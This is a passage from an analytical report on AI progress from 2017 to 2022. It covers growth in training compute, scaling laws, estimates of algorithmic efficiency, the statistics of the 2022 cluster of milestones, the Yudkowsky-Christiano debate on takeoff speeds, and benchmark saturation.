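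| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 (17.0 to 29.3) | 9-fold |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022, without the largest models | 72 | 5.7 (4.3 to 9.0) | 3,100-fold |
| Large-scale models, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 (7.7 to 17.1) | 100-fold |
| OpenAI's estimate for 2012 to 2018 | 15 | 3.4 | 700,000-fold |

The second and third eras overlap. Sevilla and colleagues think that in late 2015 a few companies began training models with about 100 times as much compute as other notable systems used, and that compute then grew separately in the two groups.

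The results depend on which systems count. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, advance the state of the art and be notable, for example through more than 1,000 citations. Papers from 2020 onwards had not had time to collect citations, so the researchers used their own judgement to decide which were notable. They also picked out the large-scale models by eye, and afterwards found a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. Systems such as DALL-E and a 3-billion-parameter T5 could reasonably be classed either way. Moving the threshold changes the large-scale doubling time only slightly, to between 10 and 12 months, but the researchers say they are not confident in the distinction between large-scale and other systems.

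Sevilla and colleagues disagree with OpenAI mostly because they chose different years and grouped the systems differently. When they looked only at the 31 systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, which came out at the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. For the years after that, they got 4.5 months. The figure for the whole period is 5.7 months, longer than for either part. This can happen because the fitted line for the early years ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, and the line for the later years starts at a twentieth of that. A few very large game-playing systems had pulled up the end of the first line.

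Cost probably explains much of this. Outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, AlphaStar at $12 million and GPT-3 at $4.6 million. A company might pay that much for a famous demonstration, but it could not increase its spending tenfold every year. Sevilla and colleagues also suggest that the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 and the difficulty of running thousands of chips together slowed the largest projects.

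The compute used to train language models grew faster than any of these trends because it started so far below that of the largest training runs. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 14,000 times the compute of the big translation model of 2017, a doubling every two and a half months. Part of the rapid progress in language after 2017 therefore came from catching up with the amount of compute companies had already used on games.

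Model size followed a similar course. Earlier work summarised by Sevilla and colleagues found that the number of parameters doubled every 18 to 24 months across all fields from 2000 to 2021. For language models, the doubling time shortened to between 4 and 8 months at some point from 2016 to 2018. The models in this report fit that range, doubling in size about every five months from the big translation model's 213 million parameters to PaLM's 540 billion.

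### What more compute buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much a transformer improves with more compute. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and recorded the loss, which is the average of the error −ln p over all predicted tokens. When they chose the best model size for each budget and had plenty of data, the loss followed a simple formula:

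L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. The table applies the formula to four budgets. The last column converts the loss, L, into a typical probability for the correct token, e^(−L).

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15% |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The returns are small but very regular, so a developer could estimate the loss of a model trained with a lot of compute from models trained with much less. The formula predicts only the loss, not individual skills such as arithmetic.

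The transformer's shape mattered little by comparison. When Kaplan and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed and varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" compared transformers with LSTMs that had the same number of parameters, the same training text and the same context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage just as well but fell behind on later ones. The transformer's measured advantage therefore depends on the length of the test passages.

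### Chinchilla's correction

In the same study, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times as much compute train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Most developers broadly followed this advice, making models larger while training on around 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best balance between model size and data in three ways: training models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time, varying the size while holding compute fixed, and fitting a formula to all the results. Each method indicated that size and data should grow at nearly the same rate, so ten times the compute should go into a model about three times as large, trained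 on about three times as much text.

Much of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for all their models and used intermediate results to represent shorter runs, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length, which distorted the comparison between size and data. Their models were also mostly smaller, many with under 100 million parameters.

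To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
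| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tests. The formula from the third method shows why:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is never fully predictable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists the fitted constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Gopher, the size term is 0.05 and the data term is 0.25, so the loss is 1.99. For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.08 and the data term is 0.16, so the loss is 1.94. Gopher would have gained far more from extra text than it did from its extra parameters. By the same formula, a model that balanced size and data well could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter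 of the compute.

The exact constants are doubtful. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and found that the published formula fit it poorly. But according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers have reproduced the main conclusion, and it holds up under sizeable changes to the analysis. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only training compute, however. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on much more text, because it costs less to run.

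Researchers usually classify Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher as algorithmic efficiency, which covers any change that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Both models were transformers, and Chinchilla needed no more compute than Gopher, so the improvement came from neither a new architecture nor extra compute.

### A 22,000-fold gain in efficiency

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how fast algorithmic efficiency had improved overall. The study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older text collection. It started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that each parameter and each training token became more effective at constant yearly rates. The fit showed how much less compute a later model needed to reach the same loss.

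By this estimate, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The researchers extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of about 22,000-fold, although later work often gives the starting year as 2012. The estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over nine years would mean a gain of anywhere from 17 million-fold down to 190-fold. No pair of models in the data showed a gain as large as 22,000-fold.

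Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. If both figures are right, the combined effect was like having 22 billion times as much compute, and physical compute accounts for 58% of that on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the improvement from one particular model to another among the factors behind it. This method adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and gives each factor its average effect. The table combines their figures for model size and data in one column, and their figures for more efficient use of parameters and data in another.

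| From | To | More parameters and data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 79% | 21% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

After the transformer arrived, almost all the improvement on these tests came from larger models and more text. "Better algorithms" in this table also includes better training data, because the method can't separate the effects of cleaner text and more efficient learning. The category leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, such as chain-of-thought prompting and the majority voting that raised Minerva's scores.

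To estimate the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues used a formula that allowed transformers a lower loss than other networks of the same size trained on the same amount of data. Their best estimate was that transformers needed 7.2 times less compute to reach the same loss, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, a 7.2-fold saving is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold gain, or almost two years of progress at the average rate.

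OpenAI's earlier *AI and efficiency* gives a much larger figure. It reports that the transformer surpassed a recurrent translation system from three years before with 61 times less training compute. But translation researchers had made other improvements in those three years, including adding attention to recurrent networks, so the transformer accounts for only part of the reduction.

Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method saves about the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. They warned that this might be wrong, because older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than transformers at small scales.

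### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption with experiments. They began with a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped individual components for older or alternative versions, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements were modest:

- Moving a step called normalisation to an earlier place in each layer saved a factor of 1.87.
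- AdamW, a newer method for adjusting the parameters, saved a factor of 1.67 over the older method.
- Rotary position encoding, a newer way to represent word order, saved a factor of 1.44.
- A newer activation function, the simple nonlinear step inside each layer, saved a factor of 1.17.
- Different schedules for the learning rate changed the result by less than 5%.

Multiplying the efficiency gains from individual components overstates the total, because the components depend on one another. When the researchers reverted four components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, whereas multiplying the individual results gives 3.55. Switching from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9 at the scale tested, compared with a predicted 21.7.

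Three other improvements were hard to test on small models, so the researchers took estimates from the literature: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenisation. Multiplying these by the measured gain of 7.9 gives a total of about 76. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of 22,000, which is about 290 times as large.

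The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the gap between them widened as compute grew. After they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, the best results for each design followed a power law:

L = a × C^(−α)

C is now measured in FLOP. The fitted values were a = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for the modern transformer, and a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the transformer's exponent is larger, its loss falls faster as compute increases.

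The growing advantage follows from these exponents. Suppose a transformer trained with compute C_T and an LSTM trained with compute C_L reach the same loss. Then

a_T × C_T^(−α_T) = a_L × C_L^(−α_L)

Solving for the LSTM's compute gives

C_L = (a_L/a_T)^(1/α_L) × C_T^(α_T/α_L)

The compute saved is the ratio of the two budgets, so both sides are divided by C_T:

C_L/C_T = (a_L/a_T)^(1/α_L) × C_T^(α_T/α_L − 1)

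With the measured exponents, the power of C_T is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so ten times as much compute makes the transformer's advantage about 2.4 times as large. If the two exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the transformer would reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. The table gives the advantage for two compute budgets. The smaller is within the range of the experiments, and the larger is close to the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models in 2023.

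| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss above the irreducible part | LSTM compute for the same loss | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 2.26 | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 37-fold |
| 10²² | 0.78 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,200-fold |

The estimated saving at 10²² FLOP, a factor of 3,200, is very rough. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.068 instead of 0.067, with nothing else changed, the factor would fall to about 1,400. If C is the LSTM's compute rather than the transformer's, the power becomes 1 − α_L/α_T, or 0.28, and the saving at 10²² FLOP is a factor of about 340.

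Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times in their own extrapolation to 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to the change from LSTMs to transformers trained by the 2020 scaling advice, 3.7 to Chinchilla's better balance of size and data, and 2.6 to everything else. The first two factors make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000 figure is 6.5 times their total, and better data, better tokenisation or many small improvements might explain the difference.

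### When spending looks like invention

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of the progress that looks like a series of inventions came from spending more on compute. Suppose nobody had improved the transformer after 2017, but developers had used 100 times as much compute. A researcher who compared each new model with an LSTM would have found that the transformer's advantage grew about sixfold (100^0.39), and might have attributed that growth to six years of small discoveries rather than to one discovery and larger budgets.

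The measured rate of progress depends on the older design chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute every year. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

Laboratories with the largest compute budgets gained the most from the transformer. At a small budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the researchers estimate that better algorithms brought a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

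We can also use the fitted curves to estimate roughly how much of the pace came from compute and how much from the architecture. The next table gives the loss above the irreducible part for an LSTM and an early-style transformer at the compute budgets of the big translation model and GPT-3. For the transformer, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a = 74.9 and α = 0.089.

| | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (2017) | 3 × 10²³ FLOP (2020) |
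|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.00 | 1.06 |
| Transformer | 1.42 | 0.61 |

Switching from the LSTM to the transformer lowers the loss by 0.58 at the 2017 compute budget and by 0.45 at the 2020 budget. Increasing compute from the 2017 budget to the 2020 budget lowers the loss by 0.94 for the LSTM and by 0.81 for the transformer. Each factor's share of the improvement therefore depends on which change is counted first. Averaging over the two orders, as Shapley values do, attributes about 37% of the improvement to the architecture and about 63% to compute.

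Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms accounted for only 11% of the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to GPT-3. The two estimates are not strictly comparable because they use different starting models and measures of performance. Compute contributed more than half of the improvement by both estimates, but the transformer's share could be anywhere from about a tenth to more than a third.

### Objections and replies

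The LSTM curve is the weakest part of this evidence. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, which implies about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of training compute, and the LSTMs were no larger. The estimates for 2023 therefore extend the curves to more than 50,000 times that compute. The estimate above for GPT-3 extends them to more than a million times, and nobody has trained an LSTM of that size to check it.

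A better LSTM might also have scaled better. The researchers used a single layer, which could seem unfair because LSTMs often had several. In the revised 2026 version of their paper, they reply that a two-layer LSTM did worse at every size and had a smaller exponent. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each design. But they acknowledge that they found very little research on scaling LSTMs, compared with years of such work on transformers, so careful tuning might narrow the gap.

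The length of the text could bias the result in either direction. The experiments used sequences of 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues had found the transformer's advantage in later parts of much longer passages, so longer sequences might have favoured the transformer even more. However, the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens at a time, which may have hurt its performance.

The 2026 version also reports how the total gain changes if the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger. The gain ranges from 485 to 35,860 if the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million if the coefficient a is kept fixed instead. The first range is more reasonable, because keeping a fixed changes the loss even where the researchers had measured it. That range includes Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000, so the experiments don't show that the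 earlier total was wrong. They differ on where the gain came from, and in these tests the transformer and Chinchilla's rebalancing still accounted for most of it.

The factor of 3.7 attributed to Chinchilla assumes that developers had followed the 2020 advice exactly, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that they don't know whether developers did. GPT-3 is a counterexample, because the 2020 formula recommends a model of about 510 billion parameters for its compute, nearly three times GPT-3's actual size.

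Data could have contributed more to progress than either study suggests. In September 2026, Patel and Han published "Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data". Gundlach and colleagues cite it and accept that new datasets could have larger effects than the ones they considered. They point to a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the makers of one newer dataset claimed a factor of ten. This comparison is reasonable evidence for 2017 to 2022, when developers mostly used the older datasets, but weak evidence for later years.

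The estimate by Ho and colleagues faces a separate objection. Whitfill argued in 2025 that newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute, so a statistical fit can overstate the gains from methods by including some that came from compute. Gundlach and colleagues report that correcting for this might reduce the estimate about tenfold. That would bring it to around 2,000, close to their own estimate of 3,360.

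Evidence from other fields is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech in which transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs, but other studies found that the architecture hardly changed the scaling exponent. In image classification, large convolutional networks closely match transformers, which suggests that the transformer contributed much less there than in language.

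All these comparisons count operations but don't measure how long they take. An LSTM must process a text one step after another, so a developer could not simply have trained one in place of GPT-3 across thousands of chips. OpenAI had found in 2018 that the growth of compute depended mainly on using more chips in parallel, and the transformer made this much easier for text. Ho and colleagues note that their estimate may undervalue the transformer for this reason. Without the transformer, some of the progress that the calculations attribute to compute would have been slower or much more expensive.

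## Whether the cluster of milestones shows acceleration

The best-known results from 2017 to 2022 came at an uneven pace. AlphaCode, PaLM, SayCan, Gato, Video PreTraining and Minerva all appeared between February and June 2022. That spring, forecasters on Metaculus predicted earlier dates for general AI than they had before.

Acceleration means the rate of progress rises and stays higher. A cluster of milestones can form even when the rate stays the same.

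### The case for acceleration

The six systems came from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI, and their tasks ranged from contest programming to planning a robot's steps, so one team's luck or one easy benchmark can't explain all six results.

The longer record also seems to show acceleration. The table of first records lists nine entries in the 46 months from June 2017 to March 2021, or about one every five months. The table of later systems lists ten in the 18 months from July 2021 to December 2022, or one every two months or less. On these figures, the rate nearly tripled. Paid forecasters also badly underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU in the same period, which suggests that the systems were improving quickly and not just getting more attention.

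### If milestones fell at random

The two tables contain 19 milestones over 67 months, counting only first records from the earlier table. Suppose each milestone was equally likely to fall in any month, regardless of the others. Each then had a 5/67 chance, or 7.5%, of falling between February and June 2022, so we would expect 1.4 milestones in those five months. There were six. The probability of exactly k is

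P(k) = C(19, k) × (5/67)^k × (62/67)^(19 − k)

Adding this up for k = 6 and above gives 0.2%, or about 1 in 500.

We picked those five months because they were crowded, so the 0.2% chance is not the strong evidence it would be if someone had named them in advance. The 67 months contain 63 different runs of five consecutive months. Multiplying 0.2% by 63 gives 12.6%, which is too high because a single cluster often fills several overlapping runs. Allowing for the overlap, the chance that some run would contain at least six milestones is about 7%. Even that figure covers only five-month runs, and we could just as well have looked for a crowded quarter or year. Google announced Minerva on 30 June, so a delay of one day would have left five milestones in the window instead of six.

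The milestones were not independent either. Minerva and the later version of SayCan both depended on PaLM. If these three count as one milestone, 17 remain, four of them in the window. The chance of a cluster that size somewhere in the period is then about 60%.

The two tables also follow different rules, which is a larger problem. The earlier one lists only the first record in each field, so it leaves out BERT, AlphaStar, GPT-2, T5, GPT-3, CLIP and the first DALL-E. The later one includes PaLM for higher scores on existing tasks, and Whisper and ChatGPT for wider access. Part of the apparent tripling therefore comes from a looser definition of a milestone. Applied consistently, the looser rule would add those seven systems to the early years and at least DeepMind's Chinchilla, from March, and Google's image generator Parti, from June, to 2022.

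The next table repeats the calculation for each of these lists. The last column is approximate.

| Milestones counted | Total | February to June 2022 | Chance for those months alone | Chance for any five months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tables | 19 | 6 | 0.2% | 7% |
| PaLM, SayCan and Minerva as one | 17 | 4 | 3% | 60% |
| Later table only, over its 18 months | 10 | 6 | 3% | 23% |
| Both tables and seven earlier systems | 26 | 6 | 1% | 30% |
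| The same 26, with Chinchilla and Parti | 28 | 8 | Under 0.1% | 3% |

The answer ranges from 3% to 60%, depending on choices about which reasonable people could disagree. People drew up these lists after the results were known, so none of them is neutral. A system that became famous is much more likely to be on one than an equally good system that nobody followed up.

Using the stricter rule throughout removes the tripling. From April 2021 to December 2022, transformers set their first records in perhaps four fields: code, mathematics, time series and weather. That is 0.19 a month, compared with 0.20 a month before. The count is debatable, since a fine-tuned GPT-2 already held the MATH record before Minerva, but three or five would not amount to a tripling either.

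### One invention copied into many fields

A single invention can produce a cluster of milestones without any coincidence. To apply it, researchers in each field have to choose tokens, collect data and beat an established method, which takes longer in some fields than in others.

Suppose an invention is useful in 20 fields, and the time from the invention to the first record in each field follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 3.5 years and a standard deviation of 1.2 years. The expected number of first records in any year is 20 times the share of the curve that falls in that year. The fourth year runs from 3 to 4 years after the invention, which is within 0.5/1.2 = 0.42 standard deviations of the mean. That range contains 32% of the curve, so the expected number of first records that year is about 6.5.

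The next table gives the result for one invention, and for a new invention of the same kind every two years.

| Year | Records from one invention | Records with a new invention every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 10.1 |

With one invention, the yearly number of records rises about 16-fold in three years and then falls. Extrapolating the growth from year three to year four would give nine records in year five, but there would be only 4.7. With a steady supply of inventions, the yearly number rises for about five years and then levels off at ten. The rise alone would look like acceleration, even though the rate of invention stayed constant.

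Of the nine fields' actual first records, two came in each of the first three years after June 2017 and three came in the fourth. They show no sign of a bell curve, but nine fields are too few to rule one out.

The example fits the 2022 cluster better if the invention is GPT-3's method of training one large network to predict the next element of recorded data. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, and the six systems followed 21 to 25 months later. PaLM and Minerva used the method directly, SayCan used a model trained with it, and AlphaCode, Gato and Video PreTraining applied similar methods to programs, control tasks and games. This explanation is plausible, but we chose both it and the five-month window after seeing the dates.

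Copying can also speed up. If each new invention reached other fields sooner than the last, breadth would grow faster even if inventions came no more often. One wave of copying isn't enough to tell whether that is happening.

### The Yudkowsky and Christiano debate

The argument over whether AI progress comes in jumps began before the cluster. In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, responded to "Takeoff Speeds", an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The two then debated it online, and MIRI (2021) published the exchange in November, three months before AlphaCode.

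Christiano expected gradual change. He argued that before anyone builds an AI system with enormous effects, someone will build a slightly worse one with effects almost as large. He also argued that when many companies spend heavily on a technology, they have already found the easy improvements, so no project gets far ahead. He attributed the jump in computer Go to earlier neglect, since individual programmers had been working on the problem before DeepMind put a large team on it. By his test, change would be gradual if the world economy doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

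Yudkowsky replied that a small change in a technology can have a very large effect. He thought an AI system could contain 95% of the ideas in a later one without having even 10% of its effects. He compared human brains with those of chimpanzees, and also used the example of a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. He contrasted multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would become about 45 at the first factor and about 22 billion at the second. He named AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 as results that had surprised people who expected smooth progress.

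Progress can be gradual and still accelerate. Christiano thought that AI might one day double the speed of AI research, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that, without any sudden jump. A smooth trend is therefore no evidence against acceleration. Progress could also return to its old rate after a single jump, so one jump is not evidence of acceleration.

The milestones of spring 2022 don't settle the debate either. Yudkowsky could point to Minerva's large gain on MATH, but Christiano could answer that Minerva combined a larger model, more mathematical text and majority voting, each of which gave an ordinary improvement.

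Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether progress could be measured. Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" His rough impression was that AI had moved faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020, which would mean a slowdown just after the transformer appeared. Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the compute needed for a fixed task falls, or how much results improve when spending stays the same. Yudkowsky doubted that such numbers would be relevant to anything important.

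After the exchange came out, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one forecast they disagreed on. Christiano at first gave less than a 4% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and later raised this to 8%. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only about two. The result is also weak evidence about whether progress comes in jumps, because his forecast reflected uncertainty about mathematics more than a prediction of sudden progress.

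### Penn Treebank and the missing jump

Yudkowsky had offered the transformer's effect on text prediction as a possible example of one key idea changing a field. Critics answered with scores on Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words of newspaper text. The usual score is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average prediction error. A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words.

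The best perplexity improved at roughly the same rate from about 2014 to 2018, with no clear break when the first transformer language models arrived. GPT-3 beat the trend, but one reader estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same score a year or two later. Christiano doubted that adding transformers would cause much of a jump in graphs of error against model size, though he had only one good graph in mind.

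This is reasonable evidence that transformers did not cause a sudden jump in the prediction of newspaper text, but weaker evidence about language in general. The collected scores begin around 2013, so they cover only about four years of progress before the transformer. Penn Treebank is also tiny, which gives a transformer trained only on its text little to learn from. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with compute, so progress on a small benchmark could look smooth even if transformers pulled far ahead at larger scales.

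Christiano and Yudkowsky, on opposite sides of the debate, had made similar points. Christiano remarked that transformers came before researchers began testing the tasks that transformers help with most. Yudkowsky said that a decisive technology might start with no big jump on existing tasks and improve much faster on tasks that few people were watching.

The explanation works well for the early transformers but less well for GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens of other text and was still only a year or two ahead. It also creates a problem for anyone who expects jumps, because if a technology can count as a sudden advance without a visible jump, it is hard to say what result would be evidence against the claim.

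Other readers objected that perplexity was the wrong measure. GPT-3 attracted attention because it could do new tasks from a few examples, and nobody had predicted from the trend in perplexity which tasks those would be. This is a good reason not to use perplexity to forecast particular skills, but it doesn't show that progress sped up, because a steadily improving model can cross the threshold for a new skill at any time.

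### How fast benchmarks saturated

If progress accelerated, new benchmarks should saturate sooner than old ones did. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that models once took decades to pass estimates of human performance on a benchmark, but by 2021 routinely did so within a few years on newer datasets. The GLUE paper described solving its benchmark as "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods" in 2018, and the benchmark was saturated within a year.

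To compare different tests, Kiela and colleagues rescaled the results so that the first score on each benchmark was −1 and the human score was 0. On SuperGLUE, the first score was BERT's 69.0 and the human score was 89.8. T5's 88.9 therefore becomes (88.9 − 89.8)/(89.8 − 69.0), or −0.04, which means T5 had covered 96% of the distance from BERT's score to the human score.

How long systems take to reach human level on a benchmark depends on how good they are when it is released, as well as on how fast they improve. Suppose that systems gain ten points a year on some fixed scale of ability and that people score 100. Systems would take eight years to match people on a test released when the best system scores 20, but only two years on a test released when the best system scores 80. Systems were already much better when later benchmarks were released, so they would have reached human level sooner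 on some of them even without acceleration.

Harder tests have the opposite effect. *Dynatask* (2022), which describes a tool for building benchmarks, explains that researchers create a new benchmark once models do very well on the accepted one. SuperGLUE, for example, was a harder successor to GLUE. If each new test is harder than the last but saturates just as quickly, progress may be speeding up even though saturation times stay the same. To separate these effects, researchers would have to measure the difficulty of old and new tests on one scale, not just compare how long each test took to saturate.

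A high score can also exaggerate what a system can do. Kiela and colleagues describe a test called Adversarial NLI, in which a model must decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Its writers received a passage and a required answer and wrote statements meant to make a strong model answer wrongly, and other people checked the examples. Models that scored above 90% on ordinary versions of the task scored no more than 50% on the test's two later rounds, where guessing gives about 33%. GPT-3, given a few examples, did barely better than chance.

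Tests of this kind have their own bias, because their makers select examples that a particular model gets wrong, which gives that model an artificially low score. A later model might do better partly because it makes different mistakes. Kiela and colleagues also had a reason to favor the argument, since they were introducing a platform for making such tests. Their platform collects new examples in rounds against the best current models, so the error rate could stay level while the models improved.

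### A survey of 3,765 benchmarks

Ott and colleagues used records from the website Papers With Code to study far more benchmarks, 3,765 in language and vision. Only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates, so the rest could not show a trend.

They measured each new record by its share of the benchmark's total improvement:

r = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first result)

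Each gain here is measured as a share of the total improvement in a test's best score. If the best score goes from 50 to 60 and then to 80, the gains are one third and two thirds. Ott and colleagues found that large gains in language clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019. They suggest that language systems improved sharply in those years while the benchmarks still had room for higher scores. They found no simple pattern in vision.

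The large gains in language came soon after the transformer and pretraining, and the number of benchmarks with new records stagnated in 2020. This rise and fall doesn't fit steady acceleration. A wave of gains from one or two inventions would produce it, as in the example with 20 fields. So would benchmarks with scores near the maximum, because they can't register a large gain however quickly systems improve.

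The formula also hides how much progress there was. Each benchmark's gains add up to 1, so a test on which scores rose from 90.0 to 90.3 counts as much as one on which they rose from 20 to 80. And because the formula divides each gain by the total improvement up to the last record, a later breakthrough would shrink the values of all the earlier gains.

Papers With Code is incomplete as well. Ott and colleagues checked a random sample of 365 of the 7,595 papers that cited at least one of 20 datasets, and found that 14 reported a record. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would report one, and the website had 95 of these, or about a third. Because the sample contained only 14 such papers, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. If the missing results are mostly recent, activity would seem to slow near the end of the period. The records in the analysis also stop in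 mid-2021, before the 2022 cluster.

### What would show acceleration

If the rate had doubled halfway through the 67 months, about two thirds of the 19 milestones should have fallen in the second half, and 13 did. But even at a constant rate, 13 or more would fall in the second half 8% of the time. A researcher would need more than 50 independent milestones to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling with an ordinary statistical test.

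Researchers would also have to fix the list in advance. They could choose a few hundred tasks and a passing score for each, then record when any system first reached that score. They would have to include tasks that nobody expected to become important, and group results from the same trained model. If the rate at which systems first reached these scores rose and stayed high after the first wave of copying had ended, that would be good evidence that progress in breadth had accelerated.

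Tracking the level of ability requires a scale that stays the same as systems change and is high enough that they don't reach the maximum score. Time horizons, which measure the length of task a system can complete, and Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, are attempts at such a scale. Acceleration would appear as a lasting increase in the slope or, for a measure that grows exponentially, as a shorter doubling time.

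Faster growth in spending could fully explain a steeper slope. Showing that research itself had accelerated would require evidence that the compute needed for a fixed result fell at an increasing rate. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is too imprecise to settle this. For language models, the time taken to halve that compute could have dropped from 12 months to six between 2012 and 2023 without anyone being able to tell.

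## The 2017 to 2022 trend against the results of 2023 to 2026

Someone who extrapolated the trends of late 2022 would have correctly predicted that training compute would keep growing, benchmark scores would keep rising, and transformers would remain the leading architecture for language. Their biggest error would have been to underestimate the length of the tasks AI could complete. By early 2026 the best AI systems could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. Extrapolating from the models of 2019 to 2022, measured on the same scale, would have given a figure well under one hour.

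Comparing progress from 2023 to 2026 with the 2017 to 2022 trend requires a scale on which both GPT-2 and a model from 2026 get a meaningful score. The benchmarks of 2022 don't provide one, because the best scores on tests such as MATH were already close to the maximum by the start of 2025.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, built such a scale from the time people need to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

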